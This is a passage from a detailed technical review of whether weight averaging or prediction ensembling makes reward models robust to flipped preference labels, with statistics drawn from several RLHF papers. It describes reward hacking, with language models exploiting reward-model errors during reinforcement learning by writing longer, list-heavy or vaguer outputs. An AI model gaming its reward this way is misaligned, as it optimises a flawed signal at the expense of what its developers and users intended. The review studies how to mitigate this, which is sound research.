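A histogram pools the differences between merging and ensembling over several pairs of runs, on an axis from −0.06 to +0.02. The merged models therefore agreed with flipped labels up to about six points less often than the ensembles did, while their advantage on other pairs was at most about two points.

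The result on flipped pairs is in the direction the theory predicts and is unlikely to be a sampling accident. The flipped quarter of the training set contains roughly 29,000 pairs, which gives an agreement rate a standard error of about 0.3 points. The validation set has only about 6,000 pairs and a standard error of about half a point, so small differences there are weaker evidence. However, both combiners were tested on the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that standard error implies.

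### A small advantage on new responses

The out-of-distribution test contains 92,000 pairs of summaries generated by PaLM-XS models, which are larger than the reward models. Some of the PaLM-XS models were only pre-trained, while others also had supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues describe weight averaging as "far better" than ensembling on this test, but in the main experiment the plotted values span less than one percentage point.

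Two runs with the same configuration but unflipped labels scored between 0.758 and 0.765 on the same test, about five points higher than the runs with flipped labels. Merging two flipped-label runs recovered less than one of those points.

Weight averaging also had a slight advantage on this test when no labels were flipped. Ramé and colleagues tried four ways of making the two models differ: taking them from different steps of one run, changing the data order, changing the learning rate and starting from different checkpoints. In all four cases, the merged model was slightly more accurate than the ensemble. In *Merge and Guide*, which also had no flipped labels, one merged value model did slightly better than the corresponding ensemble across a whole range of trade-offs between two goals.

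The advantage with unflipped labels is evidence against the idea that weight averaging does better on new responses only because it filters out flipped labels. It fits the account of Lin and colleagues, which doesn't depend on wrong labels, but it doesn't rule out some filtering, because PaLM-L's labels contain errors that runs could memorise. It is hard to tell whether the advantage grows when a quarter of the labels are flipped, because both advantages are fractions of a point and the plots are too coarse to compare them reliably.

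### Most of the memorisation remains

Validation accuracy was about 0.77, so a model that had memorised nothing should agree with about 23% of flipped labels, or 230 out of 1,000. Agreement in the main plot ranges from about 450 to 490, which is 220 to 260 above that baseline. Even if the members were at the top of this range and the merged model at the bottom, merging would have removed only 40 of the excess 260, or about 15%. The largest gap in the histogram, six percentage points, would still be less than a quarter of the excess.

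Ramé and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight more pairs of runs. The table gives the axis ranges of their plots, assuming the pairs appear in the same order for each group.

| Pair of runs | Flipped training pairs | Unflipped training pairs | Validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.886–0.894 | 0.773–0.785 | 0.710–0.716 |
| 2 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.890–0.896 | 0.760–0.775 | 0.704–0.712 |
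| 3 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.835–0.855 | 0.740–0.770 | 0.700–0.725 |
| 4 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.880–0.895 | 0.740–0.780 | 0.695–0.725 |
| 5 | 0.45–0.575 | 0.890–0.905 | 0.740–0.780 | 0.690–0.715 |
| 6 | 0.320–0.335 | 0.843–0.858 | 0.770–0.780 | 0.718–0.726 |
| 7 | 0.370–0.395 | 0.878–0.888 | 0.780–0.790 | 0.718–0.726 |
| 8 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.888–0.896 | 0.770–0.785 | 0.708–0.718 |

For pairs 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, the same calculation gives a maximum reduction of 13% to 15% of the excess. The curves may extend slightly past the last axis labels, but even with a generous allowance for this, the reduction is less than a quarter of the excess. The plots for pairs 3, 4 and 5 cover much wider ranges, probably because the two runs in each pair differed, so those ranges are weak evidence about the effect of merging.

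This evidence roughly supports the claim that the ensemble keeps what its members memorised. In the main plot, the ensemble and its members all lie within about four points of each other on flipped pairs, so the ensemble can't have removed much of an excess of more than 20 points. The weight-averaged model also keeps most of the memorised labels, though somewhat fewer than the ensemble.

A modest reduction may still fit the algebraic model, which predicts only part of the full effect with two runs. Ramé and colleagues merged six runs trained on flipped labels in other experiments, but they measured agreement with the flipped labels only for pairs. A simple test would have been to measure it for six as well. If agreement fell steadily towards 23% as runs were added, the memorisation would be mostly specific to each run. If it levelled off well above 23%, the runs would probably be fitting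 many of the flips in the same way.

They also don't report how many flipped labels both members of a pair had fitted. A small overlap would have directly supported their assumption that memorisation occurs differently in each run, though a large one wouldn't have settled the question, since two runs can fit the same label through different features.

### Weaker fitting as an alternative explanation

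The merged model was also slightly less accurate than the ensemble on unflipped training pairs. Perhaps weight averaging simply produces a model that fits all its training data a little less closely, whether the labels are right or wrong. If so, shorter training or stronger regularisation could have the same effect without requiring several training runs.

Weaker fitting would affect flipped pairs much more than unflipped ones. Suppose that a model has fitted a share $m$ of the training pairs outright and treats the rest as unseen, with validation accuracy $a$. Its expected agreement with the labels is then

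$$A_{\text{unflipped}} = a + m(1-a), \qquad A_{\text{flipped}} = (1-a) + m\,a .$$

With $a = 0.77$, reducing $m$ by four points lowers agreement with flipped labels by 3.1 points and accuracy on unflipped pairs by only 0.9 points, because the model would get most of the unflipped pairs right without fitting them. Ramé and colleagues also found a large difference between the merged model and the ensemble on flipped pairs and a small one on unflipped pairs. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that weight averaging acts on wrong labels in particular.

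The comparison with the members looks more favourable to the filtering theory. The merged model was more accurate than the members' average on unflipped training pairs and agreed less with the flipped labels. Weaker fitting alone should have lowered both accuracy on the unflipped pairs and agreement with the flipped labels. However, the merged model also generalised better than its members, and better generalisation raises accuracy on any pair the model hasn't fully fitted.

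The plotted accuracies imply that the runs had fitted about 55% of the unflipped pairs and 31% of the flipped ones. Suppose that merging raises $a$ by one point and lowers both shares by two points. Accuracy on unflipped training pairs then barely changes, because the higher $a$ adds 0.45 points and the reduced fitting removes 0.46, while agreement with flipped labels falls by about 2.2 points. If $a$ rose slightly more, or fitting fell slightly less, the merged model would be more accurate than its members on unflipped pairs. Better generalisation and a uniform reduction in fitting could together produce most of the reported pattern.

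The eight additional pairs show how much the fitting of individual runs matters. In the plots, pair 6 agrees with only about 33% of flipped labels, compared with about 47% in the main experiment. Its accuracy on unflipped training pairs was about five points lower, but its validation accuracy was about the same and its out-of-distribution accuracy was about one point higher. The excess agreement with flipped labels was around 10 points for pair 6 and 24 in the main experiment. That difference is far bigger than any produced by merging two runs.

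Ramé and colleagues don't say which settings each of these pairs used. Their runs had learning rates that differed by up to a factor of ten, and a low learning rate would be an obvious reason for weaker fitting. Weaker fitting didn't always help, since pair 3 fitted the training examples with unflipped labels about as loosely as pair 6 did and had lower validation accuracy. Still, to reduce memorisation in a reward model, it is probably worth trying different settings for a single run before training several.

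The test lacks a control, a single run stopped early or regularised more strongly to match the merged model's accuracy on unflipped training pairs. If the merged model still agreed with fewer flipped labels than that run did, weaker fitting alone could not explain the difference.

### Choosing among many summaries

Ramé and colleagues also tested whether reward models trained on flipped labels were useful for choosing responses. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates $N$ responses to each prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A PaLM model generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and T5, an older Google language model, generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts.

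They judged the chosen summaries by the control reward, which is the score from a separate PaLM-XS reward model. That model was larger than the ones under test and ranked 80.1% of the out-of-distribution pairs correctly. They also had PaLM-L, the model that had supplied the training labels, compare the summaries directly.

The merged models did better on the control reward than the best single runs and a two-member ensemble, with or without flipped labels. Merging six runs was better than merging two. The table gives the largest gain over the best single run, which is approximate because it was again read from the axes of the plots.

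| Summaries written by | Training labels | Largest gain in control reward |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | PaLM-L, unflipped | 0.14 |
| PaLM | PaLM-L, 25% flipped | 0.25 |
| T5 | control reward model | 0.125 |
| T5 | PaLM-L, unflipped | 0.35 |
| T5 | PaLM-L, 25% flipped | 0.6 |

The gains increase with the amount of noise in the labels. The gain was smallest in the third row, where the control reward model labelled the training pairs and the labels therefore matched the measure of success. PaLM-L's labels sometimes differ from the control model's, and flipping a quarter of them adds many more disagreements. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that weight averaging is more valuable when labels are noisy. However, Ramé and colleagues warn that using the control model's labels also changed how much the runs differed from one another.

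The gains from merging are modest compared with the gains from choosing among candidate summaries. With flipped labels, the control reward of the chosen summaries ranged from about 3 to 5 for PaLM and from about 3 to 6.5 for T5 as the number of candidates grew. Merging six runs added at most about 0.25 for PaLM and 0.6 for T5.

PaLM-L's comparisons of the T5 summaries show the same pattern. Summaries chosen by merged models beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons when no labels were flipped, and in about 90% when a quarter were. Every other selection method won less than half of its comparisons with the six-run merged model, and the lowest win rate was about 38% with unflipped labels and about 30% with flipped ones.

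These tests measure how well the reward models judge new summaries, which is what matters in use, but they contain no flipped training pairs. A merged model may choose better because it has memorised less or because averaging cancels other differences between runs. Ramé and colleagues also didn't test an ensemble of six, whose advantage over a single run might have grown with the noise too.

### Reinforcement learning on flipped labels

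The language model trained to write better summaries in the reinforcement learning experiments was a PaLM-XS with 8 billion parameters. Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, based on the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 when a quarter of the labels were flipped and 0.003 in the main experiments with unflipped labels.

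With flipped labels, the control reward ranged from about 4 to 7 over 10,000 training steps. Language models trained with a merged reward model reached higher control rewards than those trained with a single run or a two-member ensemble. Merging six runs instead of two also gave a higher control reward at the same distance from the starting model. Ramé and colleagues report that training with the ensemble still led to early reward hacking and clearly lower control rewards, even than training with a merge of the same two runs. This is the fairest comparison of the two methods in the reinforcement learning results because both combine the same runs.

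Here too, merging only partly offset the harm from flipped labels. In an experiment with unflipped labels and the same penalty of 0.01, the control reward reached about 10, although that training lasted longer. With reward models trained on flipped labels, merged or not, the control reward never rose much above 7.

The merged pair's advantage over the ensembled pair in reinforcement learning looks larger than their difference in accuracy would suggest. Reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a small difference in reliability can have a large effect. Ramé and colleagues suggest more specifically that weight averaging makes the reward change more smoothly as the response changes, which would give the language model a more stable signal. They cite other work on why smooth rewards are easier to learn from, but didn't measure the smoothness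 of their own reward models.

The results with flipped labels also depend on the control reward alone. Ramé and colleagues published PaLM-L's comparisons of the trained language models only for the experiments with unflipped labels.

### The 79.4% win rate

In the abstract, Ramé and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their method with a 79.4% win rate against a language model trained with a single reward model. That comparison used unflipped labels and did not include ensembling, so it isn't evidence that weight averaging resists flipped labels or beats ensembling.

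The winning language model had trained for 3,500 steps with a merge of six reward model runs, and its opponent for 3,000 steps with the run that scored best on the out-of-distribution test. PaLM-L judged the summaries. Both methods had already improved greatly on the starting model. In their slides, Ramé and colleagues report that PaLM-L preferred the summaries of the language model trained with a single reward model to the starting model's in 98.5% of comparisons, and those of the language model trained with the merge in 99.8%.

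Merging ten runs postponed reward hacking but didn't raise the best performance above what merging six achieved. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four runs, which had the lowest accuracies of the ten, limited the merged model's performance. In the algebraic model, adding runs always improves the filter, but the model assumes that all runs are equally good.

### Ensembles of only two

The ensembles in the best-of-N and reinforcement learning experiments had only two members, so comparing them with six merged runs combines the effect of the method with the effect of four extra runs. Only the comparisons between two merged runs and two ensembled runs isolate the effect of the method.

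Limiting the ensembles to two models saved a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, but much less in the best-of-N experiment with PaLM. That experiment had 120,000 summaries, so an ensemble of six would have needed 720,000 scores. Training one reward model for 10,000 steps required scoring about 2.56 million responses and updating the weights. A six-member ensemble would have needed less computation than one additional training run, and would have shown whether the larger gains came from merging weights or from using more runs.

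The selection of runs also adds some uncertainty. Ramé and colleagues ranked their runs by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test, merged the best ones, and reported accuracy on the same test, which makes the results slightly too optimistic. This doesn't favour weight averaging over ensembling when both use the same two runs, but it makes the choice of runs important. With unflipped labels, accuracy varied between about 0.752 and 0.768 depending on how many runs they merged and the order in which they added them, a wider range than the typical gap between merging and ensembling.

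A higher rank on this test also didn't guarantee that a reward model would choose better summaries. In the best-of-N experiment with T5 and unflipped labels, the run ranked second chose better summaries than the run ranked first.

### One noise rate, random flips and one task

All the experiments with flipped labels used a rate of 25%. The same rate can affect models very differently. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for one reward model and 33% for another. Because 25% lies between the two, results at that rate may not hold for other models.

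The flips were also random, whereas many real labelling errors follow a pattern. The type of noise can matter as much as the amount. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences kept almost all its performance when the ratings were systematically shifted, but lost some when half of the labels were random. Random flips are also the most favourable case for the filtering theory, because a model can fit them only by using details of individual pairs.

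All the flipped-label results come from one summarisation dataset and one small family of reward models. Ramé and colleagues later added an experiment, without flipped labels, on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. It confirmed that merging two runs gave a model at least as accurate as the two runs were on average.

Finally, PaLM-L produced both the training labels and the judgments in the direct comparisons. If PaLM-L is biased towards some superficial quality, the reward models can learn that bias, and the comparisons will then count it in their favour. Flipping labels at random doesn't reveal such an error. The control reward is a partial check because it comes from a different model, though Ramé and colleagues don't describe that model's training labels.

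### How the claims changed between versions

Ramé and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in January 2024 and published a revised version in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The flipped-label experiment stayed the same, but they softened some of their descriptions of it.

In the preprint, Ramé and colleagues wrote that weight averaging was "far worse" than ensembling on training pairs with swapped labels, which is desirable because it means less memorisation. In the conference version, they wrote only "worse". They also cut "simply" from their statement that the ensemble "memorizes the corrupted samples". The new wording better matches the plots, in which the two methods differ modestly and both retain most of the memorised labels. ICML told its reviewers that it would make the reviews of accepted papers public, so the reason for the changes may be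 in those reviews.

Other claims stayed as strong or became stronger. The revised paper still describes weight averaging as "far better" on the out-of-distribution test, although the difference in the main experiment was less than one point. The preprint said the theory implied that weight averaging "would improve" robustness to flipped labels, and the conference version changed this to "improves". Ramé and colleagues made this change without adding an experiment that linked run-specific features to the flipped labels their models memorised.

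## Other experiments on reward model ensembles with noisy preferences

Ramé and colleagues ensembled only two reward models at a time, so their results show little about how a larger ensemble would handle flipped labels. In the most detailed experiment by other researchers on larger ensembles, averaging the scores of five runs undid some of the damage from flipped labels, and more cautious ways of combining the same scores did slightly better. None of their experiments with flipped labels included a weight-averaged model. A brief search of preprints found no independent study that tested both prediction ensembling and weight averaging on the same flipped preference data, but it may have missed one.

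### A gold reward model as labeller and judge

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" reward model had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models under test had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A small language model wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They also made a copy of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, a rate they chose because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

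The gold model also scored the responses that the smaller reward models favoured, and this score serves as the control reward. Unflipped labels are correct by definition here, whereas those in the experiments of Ramé and colleagues included the labeller's own mistakes. Any difference between the two datasets therefore comes from the flips. The drawback is that a model's labels are unusually consistent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the same kind of set-up, points out that human preferences vary more.

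Each run passed through the data five times, which probably allowed some memorisation, although Coste and colleagues didn't measure agreement with the flipped labels. The runs used the same data and hyperparameters but differed in the order of the pairs and the random starting values of the output layer.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste and colleagues usually trained five runs and combined their scores in three ways. The first was the mean, $r_{\text{ENS}}$, which is ordinary prediction ensembling. The other two were more cautious:

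$$r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{unc}} = r_{\text{ENS}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(r_i - r_{\text{ENS}}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from run $i$. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score, and the uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, scaled by $\lambda$.

Suppose four runs give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 4 because of something it has memorised. The mean is 1.6, so under mean scoring this response beats another that all five runs score at 1.4. The worst-case rule gives the first response 1 and the uncertainty-weighted rule, with $\lambda = 0.5$, gives it 0.88, so the other response wins under both. If all five runs had given the first response a 4, it would have won under every rule.

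Weight averaging can't use either of the cautious rules because a merged model produces only one score. Comparing weight averaging only with the mean of the separate models' scores therefore leaves out part of what a developer gains by keeping the models separate.

### Results with a quarter of the labels flipped

Coste and colleagues used each reward model or ensemble for best-of-N sampling, choosing among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They also used the reward models and ensembles to train the language model for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In both cases they looked for overoptimisation, where the gold score falls while the reward model's own score keeps rising.

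In best-of-N sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single run by up to 30% with no labels flipped, and by up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped (the abstract gives 70%). These percentages probably exaggerate how much more useful ensembles are with flipped labels, because flips lower the single runs' score, which makes the same absolute gain a larger percentage of it.

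Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often the gold model rated the ensemble's response above a single run's, for reward models with 44 million parameters.

| Rule | Best-of-N, no flips | Best-of-N, 25% flipped | PPO, no flips | PPO, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

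Every win rate is higher with flipped labels, but only by one to three points. The PPO win rates varied by about three points depending on which single run was the opponent, so their increases are weak evidence. The best-of-N win rates varied by only about one point, so the mean's increase of 2.9 points is the clearest sign in the table that averaging scores helps more when labels are noisy.

In best-of-N sampling, the mean still overoptimised when a quarter of the labels were flipped, but the two cautious rules didn't. In PPO without flipped labels, a KL penalty of 0.01 gave the best final score for single runs and all three rules. With flipped labels, the mean scored best with a penalty of 0.1, while 0.01 was still best for single runs and the cautious rules. A penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation with both cautious rules. Single runs needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly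 reduced their performance.

The benefits of ensembling persisted when Coste and colleagues flipped 35% of the labels, and when they extended PPO to 10,000 steps. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

In best-of-N sampling with a quarter of the labels flipped, the mean won 57.7% of comparisons for the smallest reward models and 72.3% for the largest. Larger models can memorise more, which might leave more noise for averaging to remove. However, the same large ensemble won only 56.2% in PPO, and Coste and colleagues give no win rates without flips at this size, so the flips may not explain the higher win rate in best-of-N sampling.

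Picking the best single run instead would not have been easy. In one set of five, the run with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

### Noise that differs between runs

The results make more sense if each run's error on a response has two parts. One part is shared by all runs and has variance $\sigma_s^2$. The other is independent from run to run and has variance $\sigma_u^2$. The mean of $M$ scores then has an error with variance

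$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{M}.$$

An ensemble of two removes half of the run-specific variance and an ensemble of five removes 80%, but neither reduces the variance that the runs share. Ramé and colleagues used two-member ensembles, so their results probably understate how much ensembling can help. Weight averaging removes the same amount of variance to the extent that the score is linear in the weights.

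Coste and colleagues also measured the variance among the five runs' scores during PPO. It started much higher with a quarter of the labels flipped than with none. All five runs had trained on the same flipped labels, so this suggests that part of what they learned from the flips differed from run to run, as Ramé and colleagues assume. The evidence isn't conclusive, because flips might also change the overall scale of the scores, and Coste and colleagues measured the variance on new responses instead of on the flipped pairs. The variance also reflects only differences between runs, so it doesn't measure how much the runs learned from the flips in common.

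During PPO with flipped labels, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the language model was trained on their mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule, which penalizes disagreement. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that the language model trained on the mean was exploiting individual reward models that overrated its responses, and that the penalty prevented this.

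These findings count against the strongest version of the claim that an ensemble keeps what its members memorised. If averaging did nothing about the effects of flipped labels, there would be no obvious reason for its advantage over single runs to grow when labels are flipped. But the experiment doesn't settle the claim, because an ensemble might match the flipped training labels as often as its members do and still score new responses more accurately. It also provides no evidence on whether weight averaging would have done better than the mean.

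### Five pre-trainings or one

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can inherit the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this limits an ensemble. They pre-trained T5 five times at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They did not flip any labels, so their results are about diversity among runs in general.

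The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On the TL;DR summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when choosing the best of 64 new summaries. Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared their pre-training and 26% of the time if they didn't.

Eisenstein and colleagues also took the summary that each reward model scored highest and scored it with other reward models. For the largest models, the average score was 2.88 from the model that chose the summary, 2.63 from models with the same pre-training and 2.35 from models with different pre-training. The overestimate was 0.25 when measured against models with the same pre-training, less than half of the 0.53 measured against models with different pre-training. At the two smaller sizes, the first measure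 was only 27% and 29% of the second. Runs with the same pre-training therefore shared much of the overestimate, and averaging them can't be expected to remove it. The true overestimate may be even larger, because models with different pre-training can also share errors.

Ensembles were more useful when their members had different pre-training. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting language model. The reward models being tested all had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles averaged five scores.

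| Task | Single run | Ensemble, same pre-training | Ensemble, different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, changing the pre-training seed more than doubled the gain from ensembling. In reinforcement learning on the same task, the advantage of using different pre-training seeds over a shared one depended on model size. At the weakest KL penalty, the two kinds of ensemble reached almost the same reward with the largest models (2.37 and 2.36, against 1.73 for single runs). With middle-sized models, the ensemble with different pre-training seeds reached 2.04, compared with 1.56 for the ensemble with a shared seed and 1.43 for single runs.

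Weight averaging can't use this source of diversity, because separately pre-trained networks generally don't lie in a connected region of weight space. This gives prediction ensembling an advantage, but pre-training five models costs far more than fine-tuning one model five times, so few developers would do it just to get a better reward model.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members had different pre-training passed on some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues examined how language models changed during reinforcement learning and found several behaviors that the ensemble rewarded as much as its individual members did.

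In helpful dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. On TL;DR, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but reinforcement learning greatly amplified that preference. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

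The cautious rules don't help when all the members are wrong in the same way, because there is no disagreement to penalise. Weight averaging probably wouldn't help either. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the responses so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which can happen even when no labels are flipped.

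### Ensembles as a baseline for other methods

Several later papers include ensembles only as baselines for a new method, and their results under noise are less informative. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested ensembles with 25% of labels flipped. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble took the mean or minimum score of three models with different random seeds, and they used the ensembles for both best-of-N sampling and PPO.

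Yang and colleagues' own method uses a single reward model that must also keep its ability to generate text, which discourages it from distorting what it learned in pre-training. With flipped labels, its gold score peaked above 1.0 and didn't decline significantly afterwards. Most of the other reward models overoptimised more severely than without flips. They published these results only as curves and didn't discuss the ensembles separately, so the benefit of ensembling under noise is hard to quantify.

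They report that, with 400,000 training pairs and no added flips, an ensemble of three reward models raised accuracy from 72.1% to 72.8% on familiar data and from 73.4% to 76.8% on one out-of-distribution test. The regularised single model reached 73.2% and 79.8%, so at least in this case, changing how one model was trained improved accuracy more than ensembling three.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, closely followed the set-up of Coste and colleagues, again flipping 25% of labels. Their reward model has a bottleneck meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference. With it, the gold score rose steadily during PPO with and without flipped labels, whereas PPO badly overoptimised an ordinary reward model trained on flipped labels. They also tested an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, but again showed its results only as a curve.

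In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), an ensemble of two separately trained reward models scored 68.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 66.5% for a single model. These figures appear to come from training without added label flips. Zhang and colleagues also flipped 20% and 40% of the labels, but reported no ensemble results at those rates. Their main method, in which two models choose training pairs for each other, raised the score to about 77%.

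### Both combiners against a common opponent

Two papers include both WARM and ensembles as baselines on real preference data. Neither compares the two directly, but each compares both with the same third method, which allows an indirect comparison.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, proposed a change to PPO that penalises a certain shift in the language model's final layer. They compared a language model trained this way with others trained by ordinary PPO, using either a weight average of six reward model runs or ensembles of five. GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives each combiner's score against the new method, counting a tie as half a win.

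| Combiner | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% | 27.1% |
| Worst-case | 33.5% | 25.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 25.5% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 31.9% |
| Weight average | 27.5% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 32.4% |

Weight averaging did better than averaging the models' scores on all four tests, by 3.5 to 6.5 points. It did better than each of the cautious rules on two tests and worse on the other two, and the average results across the four tests were almost identical. On this evidence, a developer who can run five models could do about as well with a cautious rule as with weight averaging.

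The earlier paper by Miao and colleagues reports similar results. When both methods were scored in the same way against InfoRM, the weight average beat an uncertainty-weighted ensemble by about two to six points on three of the four tests and lost by about two points on the fourth.

These indirect comparisons are fragile because one combiner can do better than another against a third method and still lose when the two are compared directly. In the 2025 paper, the weight average also had one more run than the ensembles. The two papers share a lead author and several methods, so they aren't fully independent of each other, though both are independent of Ramé and colleagues.

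The training labels in these tests were human judgements with no added flips. Zhang and colleagues estimate that roughly 20% to 30% of the preferences in the dialogue dataset are noisy, but nobody knows which labels are wrong. The advantage of the weight average could therefore come from filtering memorised noise or from something else, such as the better generalisation that Lin and colleagues predict even with correct labels.

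### No independent comparison on flipped labels

The table summarises the experiments by the flips that the experimenters added. "Runs" means the number that they combined.

| Study | Flips added | Runs | Combiners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | 25% | 2 ensembled, 2 or 6 merged | Mean, weight average | Weight average ahead |
| Coste and colleagues | 0%, 25%, 35% | Usually 5 | Mean, worst-case, uncertainty-weighted | All ahead of single runs, but the mean overoptimised with flips |
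| Yang and colleagues | 0%, 25% | 3 | Mean, minimum | Regularised single model ahead |
| Miao and colleagues (2024), simulated labels | 0%, 25% | Several | Uncertainty-weighted | Curves only |
| Miao and colleagues (2024), human labels | None | Several | Uncertainty-weighted, weight average | Weight average ahead on 3 of 4 tests, indirectly |
| Miao and colleagues (2025) | None | 5 ensembled, 6 merged | Mean, worst-case, uncertainty-weighted, weight average | Weight average ahead of the mean and level with the others, indirectly |
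| Zhang and colleagues | Apparently none for the ensemble | 2 | Ensemble | 2.3 points ahead of a single model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | None | 5 | Mean, median and cautious rules | Different pre-training ahead of shared pre-training |

Only Ramé and colleagues tested both prediction ensembling and weight averaging on labels they had flipped. Coste and colleagues' setup would suit a replication because its models are openly available and its gold labels are correct by definition before any are flipped. However, averaging the weights of their five runs might put weight averaging at a disadvantage, because the runs began with different random output layers. A fair test would start all five runs from the same pre-fitted output layer, then both average their weights and ensemble their predictions.

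The choice of dataset would matter too. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, a single model's score on RewardBench fell by 2.1 points after training on Anthropic's dialogue data but by 23.3 points after training on Skywork, a carefully curated dataset. With Anthropic's data, prediction ensembling and weight averaging would therefore have little lost accuracy to recover. Testing several flip rates would also help distinguish filtering from better generalisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used rates from 10% to 40% to compare a Bayesian reward model with an ordinary one.

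## Does averaging weights discard what runs do not share?

Experimenters cannot control what reward models have in common when all the runs train on the same pairs. In experiments on other models, they can plant a pattern in one run's training data, leave it out of another's, and see what remains after averaging the weights. Knowledge that only one run has usually fades, while knowledge that every run has mostly stays, which is consistent with the first half of Ramé's claim. But runs trained on one preference dataset share every flipped pair in it, so these experiments also give a reason to expect that averaging will do little to filter out flipped labels.

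### Shortcuts planted in BERT

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They taught each copy a different shortcut by inserting made-up tokens into some of the training reviews and labelling those reviews by a rule. In the simplest rule, one token always meant negative and another always meant positive. In a second rule, the order of the two tokens decided the label. They trained each copy until it followed its rule on more than 95% of the test reviews containing the tokens.

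When the weights of two copies with different shortcuts were averaged, the resulting model judged ordinary reviews as well as before but lost both shortcuts. With six copies, accuracy on the shortcut tests fell to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews slightly exceeded that of the individual copies. A model trained on all the altered data together still followed most of the shortcuts, so the loss came from averaging the weights, not from combining the shortcuts.

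Zaman and colleagues then taught two model copies one shared shortcut and one separate shortcut each. The merged model lost the separate shortcuts and kept the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy. The shared shortcut was no better a guide to film reviews than the others, and survived only because both copies had learned it.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found the same in image classifiers. They added a small patch to the corner of each training image that revealed its class, by colour for some models and by a noise pattern for others. When two models had learned different patches, merging them quickly destroyed their sensitivity to both. Merging preserved most of the sensitivity when both had learned the same patch, but it dipped slightly at the midpoint if they had trained separately. The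 dip suggests that separate runs can learn the same pattern in slightly different ways.

### Articles memorised by GPT-2

Unlike a shortcut, which applies to many examples, a memorised flipped label concerns only one. A second experiment by Zaman and colleagues is closer to this kind of memorisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, three times, each time making ten passes over a different set of 3,000 news articles. The three sets shared 1,000 articles, and the other 2,000 differed between sets.

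They measured memorisation with a likelihood ratio, which compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-2:

$$R(x) = \exp\bigl(E_\theta(x) - E_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr).$$

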